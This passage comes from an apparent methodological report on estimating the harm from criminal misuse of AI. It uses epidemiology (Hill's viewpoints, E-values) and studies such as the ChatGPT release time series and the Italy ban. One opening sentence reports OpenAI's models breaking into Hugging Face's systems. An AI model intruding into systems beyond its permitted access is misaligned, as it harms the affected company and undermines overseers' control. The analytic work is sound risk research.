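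Trials also tend to hold defences fixed or omit them. Outside the trial, banks retrain their fraud filters and people learn to distrust unexpected calls, so the effect of a new technique may fade. Defenders also use AI. CSIS reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. Leaving out these responses will usually overstate the harm. But a trial can understate it if attacks overwhelm the defences, such as when staff who check suspicious payments by hand cannot keep up. Extra spending on defence is also a cost of AI misuse that a count of successful attacks does not include.

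Adoption is another source of error, because researchers running a trial give participants the tool and tell them to attempt the task. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* goes further and calculates marginal risk as if every attacker in a scenario made full use of AI. Such figures are too high while many offenders still work without it. Multiplying the trial's effect by the share of offenders who use AI only partly corrects this, since the first to adopt a tool are probably those with the most to gain from it. A trial also cannot measure how many people would never have attempted the crime without AI, or the extra attempts that added so much to losses in the earlier scam example.

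Finally, scammers compete for victims in a way that trial participants do not. If AI only helps one scammer reach a victim before another does, it displaces the second scammer without adding a victim, so adding up individual gains overstates the total effect. Someone who builds an attack tool with AI may also sell it to people who never use a model themselves, and comparing AI users with non-users would miss the effect on those buyers.

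These errors may not cancel out, so the effect on a population could be larger or smaller than a trial's figure. In the formula for scam losses given earlier, a trial supplies only *r*, the change in the success rate. The adoption rate, the number of attempts and the amount of displacement have to come from data on what offenders do.

### When the baseline moves

Mature safety-critical industries generally judge risk against a stable baseline, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). A baseline that includes competitors' latest models changes with every release. Suppose a company strengthens its safeguards only for a model that raises risk by more than 10% over the best one already available. Ten models, each 5% riskier than the last, would never trigger stronger safeguards, but together they would raise the risk by 63%. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines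 in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each model may look safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Google and Meta, acknowledges this danger and calls it "risk creep".

The danger is greatest with downloadable models, because a company can't withdraw them once thousands of people have copied them, as it can with models that run on its own servers. If the company has underestimated a downloadable model's risk, that risk becomes part of the baseline for every later model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls justifying each such release by comparison with the last a "slippery slope".

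Companies that use competitors' models as a baseline can argue that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if offenders switch to another. Williams and colleagues point out that this argument holds only if offenders know about the other model and can switch easily, and if two models together are no more useful than one. The argument is even weaker for accidental harms, such as bad medical advice, because the harm grows with the number of people who use a poorly safeguarded model.

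They also describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner can truthfully say that precautions at their mine alone would not have saved the worker. Each owner's marginal contribution is therefore zero, even though the mines together caused the death.

A partial remedy is to report both the risk a model adds over the best one already available and the cumulative risk since a fixed date, such as 2023. In the example above, the report on the tenth model would give an added risk of 5% and a cumulative risk of 63%. The Frontier Model Forum objects that a fixed baseline could put a careful company at a disadvantage if others use weaker safeguards, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. The first objection concerns how a company should respond to the cumulative figure, so it is not a reason to leave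 the figure out.

The second objection is a real measurement problem, because comparing fraud today with fraud in 2023 would mix AI's effect with the effects of everything else that has changed. Assessors can reduce the problem by comparing two groups today, one with current AI and one with only the tools of 2023. Hong and colleagues came close to this when they blocked AI for their comparison group. Such comparisons will become harder as AI spreads through search engines, office software and schools, because investigators cannot remove what participants have already learned from a chatbot, even if they block access to it.

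## Hill's nine viewpoints applied to AI harms

Researchers can't randomly assign AI to criminals, so evidence about the harm itself has to come mostly from observation. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* defines causal claims as requiring randomisation, and usage logs and surveys as supporting only claims of correlation. Epidemiologists established that smoking causes lung cancer without randomly assigning anyone to decades of smoking, a conclusion those definitions would not allow. The argument over their evidence produced a list of nine considerations that researchers still use.

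### The smoking dispute and Hill's lecture

In England and Wales, recorded deaths from lung cancer rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950), Doll and Hill compared the smoking habits of people with and without the disease. They later followed thousands of British doctors. According to *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), these studies found that smokers had 9 to 30 times the risk of non-smokers.

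In *Cancer and Smoking*, the statistician Ronald Fisher proposed two other explanations. Early cancer, or the inflammation before it, might make people want to smoke, which would be reverse causation. Or genes might be a confounder, causing both the smoking and the cancer. In a passage quoted in *Cigarette Smoking and Lung Cancer*, defenders of the findings replied that a hidden cause would have to be at least as strongly linked to lung cancer as smoking was, and nobody had found one.

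In 1964 a committee advising the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* (Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta, 2006) describes how the government picked the committee's ten members from a list of about 150 scientists, after letting the tobacco industry and others strike out any name. The committee stated five criteria in advance and judged the evidence against them.

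A year later, *The Environment and Disease* (Hill, 1965), a lecture to doctors in occupational medicine, extended the list to nine: strength, consistency, specificity, temporality, biological gradient, plausibility, coherence, experiment and analogy. Hill called them viewpoints rather than criteria. He said that none could settle whether an association was causal, and that "none can be required as a sine qua non". They were meant to help people decide whether another explanation fitted the facts as well as cause and effect did.

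*Toward AI epidemiology* cites this history to argue that society can act on AI risks without understanding how models work inside. But the evidence on AI is roughly the reverse of the evidence on smoking. The 1964 committee had a very strong association between smoking and lung cancer but a poor understanding of the mechanism. Experimenters had applied tobacco smoke to animals' lungs and failed to produce lung tumours, except possibly in dogs. With AI, testers can demonstrate much of the mechanism in an afternoon, but data on whether more people are being hurt are scarce. Some viewpoints are therefore much less useful for AI than they were for smoking.

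### Plausibility, analogy and specificity

Hill thought it helpful if a suspected cause was biologically plausible, but he did not require it, because plausibility depends on what biologists know at the time. He quoted a nineteenth-century essayist who thought it ridiculous that a traveller on an emigrant ship might catch typhus from other passengers' vermin, although body lice do spread the disease.

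For AI, plausibility means that a model can do what the causal story requires, and a capability test shows this directly. If no model could write a convincing scam email, AI-written email could hardly be driving fraud. But a positive result is only weak evidence that AI is causing harm, because a capable model would pass the test either way. Suppose an assessor starts with a 50% probability that AI is causing harm, and expects a positive capability test in 95% of cases where it is and 90% of cases where it is not. A positive test raises that probability to only 51%. A finding expected in 60% of cases where AI is causing harm and 15% of cases where it is not would raise it to 80%.

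Analogy has the same weakness. Hill argued that once doctors knew thalidomide and rubella could harm a fetus, they would rightly accept slighter evidence against another drug or virus in pregnancy. An assessor can point out that bulk email software made fraud cheaper and that AI is similar. A sceptic can answer that photo-editing software also made forgery easier, and that people learned to distrust photographs. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, observe that inventive scientists can find analogies everywhere. Because testers choose tasks that resemble known crimes, a capability test usually supplies an analogy already, so analogy adds little to plausibility.

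Specificity fails for a different reason. Hill used the term for an association confined to one group of people and one kind of illness, and illustrated it with nickel refiners in South Wales. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of about 1,000 workers and pensioners died of lung cancer, compared with one expected from national rates. Eleven died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, compared with an expected fraction of one. Deaths from causes other than cancer numbered 67, compared with an expected 72. The excess deaths came from two particular cancers, which made a general explanation such as poverty unlikely.

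General-purpose AI will almost never show specificity, because people use the same model for fraud, homework and medical questions, and fraud has many causes besides AI. Hill warned against insisting on specificity. He noted that before anyone knew about bacteria, people who insisted on it would have wrongly cleared milk, which could spread scarlet fever, diphtheria and typhoid.

Part of Hill's specificity viewpoint is still useful in the form of a negative control, an outcome or group that AI should not affect. Phillips and Goodman, in *Causal criteria and counterfactuals; nothing more (or less) than scientific common sense*, use the example of helmets. If helmets work, their wearers should have fewer head injuries but as many injuries elsewhere. If wearers also break fewer legs, they are probably just careful people. Similarly, if AI-written email is raising losses, thefts of cheques from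 letterboxes should not rise too. If they do, hardship or better reporting may explain both increases. But the control has to be chosen carefully. If thieves switch from stealing cheques to email fraud, cheque theft will fall, and an assessor who uses it as a benchmark will overstate the harm AI has added.

### Six tests that can tell causes from coincidences

The remaining viewpoints are temporality, strength, consistency, gradient, coherence and experiment. The evidence on each can differ depending on whether AI is causing harm, and a capability test does not establish any of them. The table gives examples for fraud.

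| Test | Supports the claim that AI causes the losses | Counts against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temporality | Losses start to rise after criminals adopt AI | Losses were already rising as fast before they adopted it |
| Strength | Attempts with AI succeed far more often than attempts without it | The gap closes when investigators compare equally skilled gangs |
| Consistency | Bank records, police reports and victim surveys agree | Better-controlled studies find smaller effects or none |
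| Gradient | Losses rise most where criminals use AI most | Losses rise just as much where criminals hardly use it |
| Coherence | Gangs' own messages show AI doing the step that improved | Losses grow mainly in frauds where AI has no role |
| Experiment | Losses fall when criminals lose access to AI | Losses hold steady although criminals have no substitute |

Temporality, meaning that the cause comes before the effect, is the only one of Hill's viewpoints that a true cause must satisfy. Hill asked whether certain jobs give people tuberculosis or whether people prone to tuberculosis take those jobs. The order can also be hard to establish with AI. A gang may turn to AI because banks have started blocking its old methods, in which case its failures led to the AI use. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem for chatbots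 and depression, since teenagers prone to depression may seek out a chatbot for support.

The usual mistake with AI is to date the cause from a model's release instead of from when people begin using it to do harm. Suppose a company releases a model in March, fraud losses start climbing in May, and fraudsters begin using the model in October. The losses follow the release, but they start climbing five months too early for the fraudsters' use of the model to be the cause. Using the release date can also lead an analyst to miss real harm. If losses instead start climbing in November, an analyst who looks for a jump in March will find nothing and may wrongly clear the model. Parikh and colleagues note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but that figure is little evidence of when criminals began using it. The date of the harm matters too, because a victim may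 report in December a loss that occurred in June.

Even with the right dates, temporality is easy to satisfy. Every crime wave that began after criminals adopted AI also began after many other changes, so this order of events rules out few other explanations. Timing is more informative when the crime wave began first, because AI then can't have started it.

### Strength and consistency

Hill put the strength of the association first. Cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers. Any other explanation for so large a gap would have to be so closely tied to smoking that researchers should have noticed it. Smokers' death rate from coronary thrombosis was at most double that of non-smokers, so Hill found it much easier to imagine that diet or lack of exercise played a part.

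*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) puts this argument into mathematical form with the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain away a result. For a relative risk (RR) above 1:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

A relative risk of 10 has an E-value of 19.5. To explain it away, a confounder would have to be 19.5 times as common among the exposed as among the unexposed and multiply the risk of harm by 19.5, or be weaker in one respect and stronger in the other. The E-value is 3.4 for a relative risk of 2 and only 1.4 for a relative risk of 1.1.

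Criminal skill could easily reach 3.4. In the earlier scam example, skill only doubled the success rate, but it produced the whole apparent effect of AI because every gang that used AI was skilled and no other gang was. A 10% rise in reported losses is even easier to explain away, because a modest change in victims' willingness to report could account for it.

A weak association can still reflect a real cause. Rothman and Greenland point out that a relative risk depends on how common the other causes are. If AI adds 50 victims to a type of fraud that already has 1,000, the ratio is 1.05. If it adds 50 to a type that has five, the ratio is 11, although the same number of people lost money because of AI. For this reason, Hill used ratios to judge whether smoking was a cause and absolute differences to count the extra deaths.

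Comparisons can also understate a real effect. Parikh and colleagues distinguish "not using AI" from "not exposed to AI", since algorithms shape what non-users see and how institutions treat them. A study that compares chatbot users with everyone else may therefore compare two exposed groups.

Experts who expect a strong association can fail to recognize a real cause, as the Surgeon General's committees did with smoking and bladder cancer. Parascandola and colleagues pooled the case-control studies available for the 1964 and 1982 reports, and found that neither report called smoking a cause of any cancer with a pooled odds ratio below 3. (For a rare disease, an odds ratio is close to a relative risk.) The pooled odds ratio for bladder cancer was 2.3 for the first report and 2.0 for the second, but later research clearly linked the disease to smoking. An assessor who applied the same threshold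 to AI would dismiss every rise in the earlier table of scam losses, including the case in which AI users sent ten times as many messages and total losses nearly tripled.

Consistency means that different investigators find the same association in different places and by different methods. By 1964, the association between smoking and lung cancer had appeared in 29 studies that looked back at patients' smoking and seven that followed smokers forward. Hill valued the variety of studies more than the number, since repeating a study in the same way repeats any flaw in its method. In his example, researchers ask ulcer patients about recent domestic crises and use hernia patients for comparison. A man whose wife has just left him must still go to hospital with a perforated ulcer, but he can put off a hernia operation. The hernia patients will therefore report fewer recent crises, and crises will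 seem to cause ulcers however many hospitals repeat the study.

Studies of AI harms can agree because they share the same error, for example if they all identify AI-written messages with the same unreliable detection software. Agreement is more convincing when the studies' likely errors differ. Deliberately comparing such studies is called triangulation. For example, a bank's payment records miss customers who never complain, while a survey of victims depends on their memory. If both show the same rise in fraud, neither weakness easily explains it.

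A true cause may also have different effects in different places, and an assessor can learn from those differences by predicting them. If AI helps foreign gangs mainly by translating, losses should rise more in countries whose language few of those gangs could write before. Equal rises everywhere would be more consistent but would count against that hypothesis. Rothman and Greenland also warn against calling results inconsistent because some are statistically significant and others aren't. Two studies might both estimate a 20% rise in losses, with a range of 5% to 37% in the larger study and −10% to 60% in the smaller one. Only the larger study's result is statistically significant, but the estimates are the same.

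### Gradient, and how defenders can hide it

Among the British doctors, the yearly death rate from lung cancer rose with the amount smoked, from 0.07 per 1,000 for non-smokers to 0.57 for those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 for 15 to 24, and 2.27 for 25 or more. Hill thought this gradient greatly strengthened the case that smoking causes lung cancer. For AI, the dose could be the share of attacks that use it, the number of AI-written messages people receive, or the hours they spend with a chatbot.

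Gradients can be spurious. Down syndrome becomes more common with each successive birth, but only because mothers are older by then. Similarly, if better-organised gangs use more AI, losses will rise steadily with AI use even if the gangs' organisation causes the whole increase. A true cause can also lack a clear gradient. Fisher (1959), in *Inhaling*, reasonably assumed that if smoke caused lung cancer, inhalers should have been much more common among the cancer patients. He argued that Doll and Hill's first study had failed to show this, but he was wrong to doubt that smoking causes lung cancer.

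A true gradient may disappear because defenders use AI too. For example, criminals could make the same number of attempts against each of four industries, with AI doubling an attempt's chance of success. If the companies facing the most AI-assisted attacks install the best AI filters, the number of successful attacks may not rise with the share that use AI.

| Share of attempts using AI | Victims without AI filters | Share of successful attempts the filters stop | Victims with AI filters |
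| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| 10% | 110 | 10% | 99 |
| 30% | 130 | 20% | 104 |
| 50% | 150 | 30% | 105 |

AI doubles the success rate of attempts that use it, but someone who saw only the first and last columns would conclude that it hardly matters to attackers. Investigators therefore need to measure what both attackers and defenders are doing. Chatbots may present a different problem. Parikh and colleagues suggest that moderate AI use could benefit health while extreme use harms it, in which case harm would fall and then rise as use increases.

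### Coherence and experiment

Coherence, for Hill, meant that a causal explanation should not seriously conflict with what is known about the disease. Lung cancer and cigarette smoking had risen over the same generation, and men, who smoked more, died of lung cancer more often. Pathologists had also found changes in the airways of smokers.

Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, found limited use for coherence, partly because epidemiologists have never separated it clearly from plausibility. The two are easier to separate for AI, where plausibility concerns what a model does in a test and coherence concerns the traces its use should leave elsewhere. If AI text is driving a rise in fraud, seized phones should contain prompts as well as scripts, gangs should employ fewer writers or send more messages, and victims should describe more fluent approaches.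 A capability test does not provide any of this evidence. Parascandola and colleagues found that coherence was one of the two most influential criteria in the smoking reports, although the committees defined it broadly enough to include gradient and plausibility.

Assessors can make almost any set of facts fit a hypothesis afterwards. For example, they could take rising losses as evidence that AI is powerful, but also explain flat losses by saying that criminals are holding it back for something bigger. They can guard against this by writing down beforehand which facts would count against the hypothesis. Missing evidence should count against it less than evidence that contradicts it, since police may not have looked.

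One of Hill's viewpoints was what he called experiment, by which he mainly meant taking the suspected cause away. In 1923 a Welsh nickel refinery changed its processes for reasons unrelated to cancer. Among men who had joined earlier, 13 died of nasal cancer between 1948 and 1956, compared with 0.1 expected at ordinary rates. No man who started after 1923 had developed it. Although nobody had identified the chemical responsible, Hill doubted that anyone would hesitate to accept the hazard as proven.

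The equivalent for AI would be a sudden loss of access, as when a company bans a group of accounts, tightens a model's safeguards or has a long outage. Parikh and colleagues propose using such policy changes as natural experiments, in which events rather than researchers change the exposure. An uplift trial is better controlled, but removing access tests the whole chain from capability to harm.

The effect of removing a suspected cause can still be misread. Rothman and Greenland point out that draining a swamp reduces malaria, which would once have looked like proof that swamp gas causes the disease. Draining works because it also removes the mosquitoes. Similarly, if police shut down a service that sells AI-written scams and arrest the people running it, losses may fall because of the arrests rather than the removal of the AI. If losses don't fall, the customers may have moved to another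 model within a day. That result would suggest that removing one model prevents little harm, but not that AI as a whole adds none.

### Why the viewpoints don't add up to a score

Many researchers have used Hill's list as a checklist. *Dietary Glycemic Index and Load and the Risk of Type 2 Diabetes*, a review of carbohydrates and diabetes, gave one point for each viewpoint satisfied and called a total of 4 to 6 "moderate" confidence in causation and 7 to 9 "high". Applied to AI, this method would produce alarming ratings from very little evidence. Any crime that a model can assist and that has risen since criminals began using AI would earn one point each for plausibility, analogy and temporality, and a sympathetic assessor could find enough supporting facts to award a fourth for coherence. Those four points would make the rating "moderate", even if nobody had compared victims with and without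 the exposure.

Phillips and Goodman (2004), in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, complain that checklists of Hill's viewpoints include no method for deciding when a viewpoint is satisfied or how to combine the answers. They knew of no study that had checked whether conclusions reached with these checklists hold up better than others. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* argues that the list's value shrinks towards zero as a causal system becomes more complex. People most want help with complex systems, such as those in which attackers, defenders and AI models all keep changing.

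The opposite misuse is to treat any unmet viewpoint as grounds for ruling out causation. *Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence* stresses that Hill's viewpoints were never intended for dismissing a possible cause. An AI company would make this mistake if it cited a missing dose-response gradient or a relative risk of 1.3 as proof of safety.

Rothman and Greenland find exceptions to nearly everything on Hill's list, and conclude that epidemiologists should measure the size of an effect, and the errors in that measurement, rather than rule on whether the effect exists. They do see merit in a middle course, which is to turn the viewpoints into tests that rival explanations can fail. When researchers found more womb cancer among women taking oestrogen, critics suggested that the drug merely caused bleeding, which sent women to doctors who then found cancers already there.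 If so, the risk should have been highest among women who had only just started treatment. But the association was the same in recent users whether they had taken oestrogen for a short or a long time, so early detection could explain only a small fraction of the cases.

A similar dispute could arise over cyberattacks. If companies report more AI-assisted intrusions, attacks may have increased, or the companies may have bought better detection software. Better detection would raise the number of intrusions found but not the number of factories that stop work, so an assessor learns more by checking both figures than by awarding a point for the rise in reports.

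### Causal diagrams and graded evidence

Shimonovich and colleagues tried to improve the list by matching each viewpoint to newer methods. One is the causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. To draw one, investigators must state their assumptions, including which confounders they must account for before they can trust a strong association or a gradient.

The industry with 105 victims in the table above shows why this matters. Suppose its companies bought AI filters only because criminals had begun using AI. The diagram then has an arrow from attackers' AI to the filters and another from the filters to the victims. Without attackers' AI, there would have been no filters and 100 victims, so AI added five. If the companies would have bought the filters anyway, the first arrow is absent. Without attackers' AI, the filters would then have cut 100 victims to 70, so AI added 35.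 The data are identical in both cases, so an investigator cannot use statistical adjustment to determine which number is right. The investigator has to know why the companies bought the filters.

The other main method is GRADE, a system that medical reviewers use to rate their certainty in a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers lower the rating for bias, unexplained disagreement between studies, imprecision, unpublished results and indirectness, meaning that the study's population or outcome differs from the one in question. They can raise the rating of observational studies for a large effect, such as a relative risk between 2 and 5, or for a gradient.

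Suppose a small randomised trial finds that AI helps students write more convincing phishing emails. Its certainty rating as evidence about money lost to crime would start at high, then drop at least one level for indirectness and another for imprecision. A sound observational study of actual losses would start at low and might stay there. Both would offer low certainty, but a larger trial would fix only the imprecision, leaving the indirectness of the trial evidence and the confounding in the observational study.

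Shimonovich and colleagues doubt that a gradient should raise confidence in a causal effect as much as GRADE allows, because confounding can easily produce one. They also note that GRADE gives natural experiments no higher a starting rating than other observational studies. This is a serious drawback for AI, since natural experiments may be the best evidence available on harm in the population.

### What a single good study leaves open

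Hill's list is still needed alongside diagrams, gradings and better study designs, partly because even an excellent study can't show whether its results fit everything else that is known. Assessors check this when they look for coherence, one of Hill's viewpoints. Suppose a careful study of one bank's customers finds that criminals use AI in 40% of fraud attempts and that these attempts succeed three times as often as the rest. If this held across the country and nothing else changed, total fraud would be 80% higher than without AI. If national losses have risen by only 5%, the study's findings don't fit the national figures. The bank may be unusual, defences may have improved, or much of the added fraud may be displacement.

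The other reason is that the exposure keeps changing. Parikh and colleagues observe that the most rigorous studies of AI's effects used models that newer ones have surpassed. A trial of a cancer drug remains informative for as long as doctors prescribe that drug, but the model in an AI study may be obsolete by the time the results appear. Only a series of studies can show whether an effect is consistent across successive models, including whether it grows as they improve.

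## Observational studies that can separate AI from other changes

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 gave researchers an obvious date at which to look for an effect of AI on crime. One study of cybercrime reports did this with an interrupted time series, in which investigators fit a trend to the data from before an event and extend it to estimate what would have happened without the event. The study found an immediate rise of more than a million reports a week, but several ordinary changes could have produced the same rise.

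### A jump in reports after ChatGPT's release

The study's model has four terms:

*Y* = β₀ + β₁*T* + β₂*X* + β₃*S*

Here *Y* is the number of reports in a week, *T* is the number of weeks since the data began, *X* is 0 before the release and 1 after it, and *S* is the number of weeks since the release. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the trend before the release, β₂ is the immediate change in level at the release, and β₃ is the change in the trend afterwards.

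The researchers fitted this model to reports from two websites. On AbuseIPDB, system administrators list the IP addresses of machines that attack theirs. The site publishes only its latest 30 days of data, so the researchers used a web archive to collect 464,190,074 reports from January 2022 to October 2023. They also used 281,115 reports from January 2021 to October 2023 from Chainabuse, where people report cryptocurrency scams.

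| | Malicious IP addresses | Cryptocurrency scams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weekly growth before the release | 14,110 | 4.2 |
| Step at the release (95% interval) | 1.12 million (0.63 to 1.61 million) | 722 (416 to 1,028) |
| Change in weekly growth (95% interval) | −16,670 (−35,300 to 1,960) | 10.2 (0.3 to 20.1) |
| Weekly growth after the release | −2,560 | 14.4 |
| Step as a share of the expected level | 24% | 76% |

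The last two rows follow from the study's estimates. For example, reports of malicious addresses would have reached about 4.6 million a week by the release on the original trend, and 1.12 million is 24% of that.

The −16,670 is the change in the trend, although the researchers interpret it as a slight fall in cybercrime after the jump. Reports went from rising by 14,110 a week to falling by 2,560, so the gap between them and the extended earlier trend shrank from 1.12 million a week to about 330,000 by the end of October 2023, or from 24% to 6%. The estimated change in trend is uncertain, but if AI was driving the attacks, the gap should have widened as more criminals adopted the tool and learned to use it.

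The scam reports fit that explanation better, because their number jumped and then grew faster. But when the researchers controlled for the price of Bitcoin and allowed for autocorrelation, the tendency of busy weeks to follow busy weeks, the faster growth was no longer statistically significant. The estimated jump hardly changed, at 700 reports a week, but its interval widened to between 58 and 1,342. The published coefficients also imply only about 164,000 scam reports over the whole period. A regression of this kind should reproduce the total of its data, so the researchers must have left out many of the 281,115 reports or counted them differently.

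### What else changed at the end of 2022

The study has no control series, which would be a set of reports affected by the same outside events but not by AI. Without one, the estimated effect of ChatGPT includes the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time and lasted. The researchers acknowledge that confounders may have influenced the results. Reports of a rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 raise the same problem.

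Growth in reporting is a possible confounder. AbuseIPDB was already running by March 2016, so its launch can't explain a jump in 2022, but a few new contributors could. AbuseIPDB's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a limit of 1,000 reports a day for free accounts and 3,000 for verified webmasters, who can set their servers to report automatically. The jump of 1.12 million a week is 160,000 a day. If the limits were the same in 2022 and the study counted every report, 160 new free accounts reporting at their limit could have produced it.

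The reports are also a poor measure of actual harm. AbuseIPDB describes criminals using automated software to scan and attack millions of targets around the clock, so administrators mostly log attempts. This kind of scanning doesn't require a chatbot.

Chainabuse has a more serious problem because the study's scam data begin in January 2021, before the site's public launch. TRM Labs' *TRM Announces Launch of Chainabuse* (2022) gives the launch date as 18 May 2022, when the site held "hundreds of reports", but the study's fitted trend implies roughly 50,000 reports dated before then. Only the last 28 of the 100 weeks before ChatGPT's release fall after the launch, and a new reporting site usually receives more reports as people hear of it.

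The earlier reports may have come from another site. On 11 October 2023, the day after the study's data end, TRM Labs (2023) announced that it had bought Bitcoinabuse.com and combined both sites' past reports. It is unclear whether the study's data include the imported reports. If they do, the series combines records from sites with different users, and a change in either site's popularity could look like a change in the number of scams.

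The cryptocurrency exchange FTX also collapsed in the month ChatGPT was released, filing for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Scammers could have offered to recover customers' lost deposits, and people who had just read about a huge fraud may have been more willing to report a small one. Controlling for the price of Bitcoin doesn't solve this problem, because the price doesn't measure how many people were anxious, angry or looking for their money.

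The suddenness of the jump is a reason to doubt that AI caused it. If AI doubled the number of attacks a criminal could make, a 24% jump would require 24% of attack activity to switch to AI almost at once. The 76% jump in scam reports would require about three-quarters of scammers to switch that quickly.

Criminals' own discussions suggest a slower start. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) counted mentions of AI in nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a dark web discussion forum. Mentions rose from 1.4 per month before ChatGPT's release to 29.1 per month after it, but 62% of them were in the hacking community. The first mention appeared 18 months after the release in the community about banks, and 27 months after it in the one about money laundering. These dates are only a rough guide to when criminals began using AI, since some may use it without mentioning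 it and others may only talk about it. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), which draws on several datasets from the cybercrime underground, also found only some early adoption, mainly in existing schemes that make small profits at large scale.

*Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) examines scam messages posted on Reddit and finds that scams asking the victim to reply rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, as chatbots became widely available. AI could plausibly help with these scams by keeping up the conversation with the victim. But the timing alone can't separate AI's effect from a change in which scams criminals preferred or which messages Reddit users chose to post.

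### How strong would another cause have to be?

The E-value, introduced in the previous section, quantifies this doubt. A step of 24% corresponds to a relative risk of 1.24, so the E-value is 1.24 + √(1.24 × 0.24), or about 1.8. A hidden factor could explain away the whole step if it were 1.8 times as common after the release as before it and multiplied the number of reports by 1.8.

Investigators can also calculate an E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. *Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study* reports this E-value as well as the one for the estimate itself. For malicious addresses, the lower limit is a step of 14%, which gives an E-value of 1.5. The E-value for scam reports is higher, at 2.9, but in the version that controls for Bitcoin's price, the lower limit is a step of about 6%, which gives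 an E-value of only 1.3.

Even 1.8 makes the result look sturdier than it is. The E-value assumes that the hidden factor is equally strongly linked to the exposure and the outcome. More generally, if the factor is *a* times as common after the release and multiplies reports by *b*, the largest relative risk it can produce on its own is:

*a* × *b* / (*a* + *b* − 1)

When *a* and *b* are both 1.8, this comes to about 1.24. But suppose a large hosting company started sending its logs to AbuseIPDB in December 2022. Its logs would be absent before the release and present throughout the period after it, so *a* would be infinite and the formula would reduce to *b*. The company would then only have to raise the number of reports by 24% to produce the same bias. Before-and-after studies are especially exposed to such confounders, because a new contributor, law or website design can appear on a particular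 date and remain.

The statisticians Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced the E-value in 2016, according to *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*. In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) accept that researchers sometimes misuse it. But they cite a sample of 69 papers without E-values, of which 52 apparently did not discuss unmeasured confounding. An assessor who calculates an E-value at least has to ask what the hidden factor might be. Several hidden factors could explain the cybercrime study's result, and none would have to be very strong.

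### Comparing places with different access

A better design includes a comparison group that went through the same period without the same change in AI. Difference-in-differences compares the change in the exposed group with the change in this comparison group. Suppose reported fraud rises by 24% in countries whose residents gain access to a model and by 20% in similar countries whose residents don't. If fraud would otherwise have grown equally in both, AI accounts for about four percentage points of the rise, and the other 20 come from changes that affected both groups. Investigators can't observe whether growth would have been equal, but they can check whether fraud grew at similar rates in both groups before access began.

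In 2023, Italy's data protection authority objected to ChatGPT on privacy grounds, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy from 31 March until late April. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with those in Austria and France, using the activity of more than 8,000 people on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

On the first two working days after the ban, Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation became about half as likely to release a finished piece of software, relative to programmers in the other countries. The drop was 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 2.4% a day, and it disappeared over the next three working days. The ban had no detectable effect on the programmers' total activity, or on programmers who listed no organisation.

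Italians also began looking for ways around the ban. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) estimated what would have happened without the ban by using a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to resemble Italy beforehand. Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, were 20.6 percentage points higher in Italy than in the synthetic control over the working week, on a relative scale of search interest. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that output fell because programmers spent time on workarounds, not because they were working without AI. The ban may therefore have been a poor test of how people work without ChatGPT.

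*Beyond Code* (2025) compared Italian developers with those in France or Portugal before, during and after the ban. Including the period after the ban makes the design stronger, because an effect of losing access should appear when the ban starts and fade when it ends, and few unrelated changes would start and end on the same dates. One limitation noted in the paper is that the mix of users may differ between countries, which could bias the comparison.

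These studies measured software development and attempts to get round the ban, not harm. Repeating them for fraud would be harder, because the ban applied only to people in Italy, and a criminal in another country could still use ChatGPT to defraud Italians. Italian and French victims would therefore have had nearly the same exposure, and comparing them would reveal little. An analyst would need to measure crimes committed from Italy instead, but criminals hide their locations more carefully than programmers do. Few criminals may have depended on ChatGPT by April 2023, so a finding of no effect would have meant little.

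Comparing speakers of different languages may work better. Suppose a new model is the first to write fluent Hungarian, while earlier models already wrote fluent Spanish. Exposure to fluent AI text would then increase much more for Hungarian speakers than for Spanish speakers, wherever the criminals live. If this text helps criminals commit fraud, scams that depend on conversation should rise more among Hungarian speakers. The comparison would fail if Hungarian banks introduced instant payments in the same month, so investigators would want to study several languages that models learned to write at different times.

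### Placebo dates and negative controls

Investigators can test a before-and-after design by running it on dates when nothing relevant happened. If 10 of 40 false release dates produce a jump at least as large as the real one, a jump of that size is unremarkable, however small its p-value. For false dates before the real release, they should use only pre-release data, or the real jump may affect the results. They can also use false places, for instance by pretending that OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Portugal instead of Italy.

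A placebo date is useful only if access to AI did not change on that date. The true date should be when offenders began using AI, which investigators can sometimes find directly. A study described two sections below compares a propaganda site's output before and after the site started using AI.

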